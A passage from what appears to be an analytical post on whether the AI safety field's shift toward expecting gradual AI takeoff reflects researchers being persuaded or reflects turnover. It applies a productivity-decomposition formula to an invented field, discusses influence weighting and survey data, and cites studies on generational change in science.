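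The length of the period also matters, because someone who counts as a joiner in a five-year comparison can count as a stayer in some of the yearly ones. At Todd's growth rate of about 27% a year, up to 79% of the researchers in any year could have been in the field the year before. Adding up five yearly comparisons would therefore attribute more of the same shift to persuasion than a single five-year comparison would.

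If the shift was largely over by the summer of 2017, as Daniel remembered, the limits for 2017 to 2022 do not apply. Based on McAleese's list, people who had stayed since 2015 could have made up as much as 56% of the 2017 field (22 of 39) if organisations grew steadily, or 41% (45 of 110) if their staff numbers never changed. Persuasion could therefore explain much more of an early shift than of a late one.

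### Weighting by influence

Long-standing researchers may have more influence than newcomers. Suppose everyone in the invented field has equal influence at the start, but each stayer has five times a joiner's influence at the end. Stayers then have 43% of the influence in the final field, although they are only 13% of its members. The influence-weighted share of gradualists rises from 30% at the start to 68% at the end. Under Melitz and Polanec's formula, persuasion accounts for 65% of that change, compared with 58% when everyone is weighted equally. Multiplying the stayers' rise by their final weight gives 28% instead of 8%.

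The adjustment can also lower the 28%. Daniel thought some members of the younger generation had become prominent. If each joiner has twice a stayer's influence, the figure falls to about 4%.

Influence can be very unequal. McAleese fitted a curve to the number of posts each author had published on the Alignment Forum in six months. The curve gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and six with three. If it is extended to six posts per person, about 27% of authors write half of all the posts. Post counts measure only one kind of influence, and a funder or research director may have more effect on the field without posting there.

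Weighting can also make a change in influence look like persuasion. Suppose none of the 40 stayers changes their mind, so 14 are still gradualists and 26 still are not. If each gradualist comes to have three times the influence of each of the others, the gradualists' weighted share among stayers rises from 35% to 62%. This 27-point rise would appear in the first part of the formula as persuasion.

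Melitz and Polanec dealt with this by splitting the stayers' contribution in two:

*stayers' contribution = change in their unweighted average + change in how strongly influence goes with the view*

Here the unweighted average does not change, so the whole 27 points come from the shift in influence. Such shifts can be large. In Slovenia, about a quarter of the total increase in output per worker came from more productive surviving firms gaining a larger share of employment. Separating changes in the unweighted average from shifts in influence in AI safety would require knowing each researcher's view and influence at both dates.

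### Why 69% is not the stayers' rate

Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, by any amount, since they entered the field. This is not the number the formula needs for the stayers, which is the share who were gradualists at each of two fixed dates.

In the invented field, 35% of the stayers are gradualists at the start, so their share cannot rise by 69 points. If 69% of the other stayers became gradualists, the share would rise by 45 points, to 80%. But people can lower their estimate without becoming gradualists, either because they still think a sudden takeoff likely (going from 90% to 70%, for example) or because they were gradualists already (going from 30% to 20%). If this were true of everyone who lowered their estimate, and nobody else changed sides, the share would not rise at all. If everyone who was not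 yet a gradualist lowered their estimate enough to become one, the share would rise by 65 points.

Even these figures treat the survey as a measure of belief in sudden takeoff, although it asked only about the causes of a catastrophe.

### Persuasion before entry

Arguments or evidence may still have played a part when joiners account for much of a field's shift. Suppose 40% of the 260 joiners in the invented field expected a gradual takeoff when they first read about AI risk, and 75% did by the time they joined. Then the number of gradualists among them rose by 91 before they entered, which accounts for 30 of the 43 points in the field's shift. Together with the rise of ten among stayers, these changes of mind account for 78% of the shift, although persuasion inside the field still accounts for only 8%.

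If someone moved toward the gradual view after reading Christiano's 2018 post and took their first job in the field in 2019, their change of mind would count as turnover. To detect this change, a survey would have to ask joiners what they believed both when they first encountered the subject and when they entered the field.

Arguments can also change who joins without changing anyone's view of takeoff. For example, a machine-learning researcher might have always expected gradual progress and thought AI was dangerous only if it advanced in a sudden jump. If an argument that people could also lose control of AI gradually convinces her to start working on safety, the field gains a gradualist.

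Research on other sciences gives further reason not to assume that views spread through turnover lack evidence. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied areas of the life sciences in which a leading scientist had died prematurely. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Other scientists evidently found this work useful, though citations don't prove that it was right.

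A field's views can change without turnover. The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, but Sobchuk and Beheim describe the evidence for this as mixed. In one study they cite, geologists accepted plate tectonics without a change of generation, and older scientists accepted it more readily than younger ones, arguably because their jobs were more secure.
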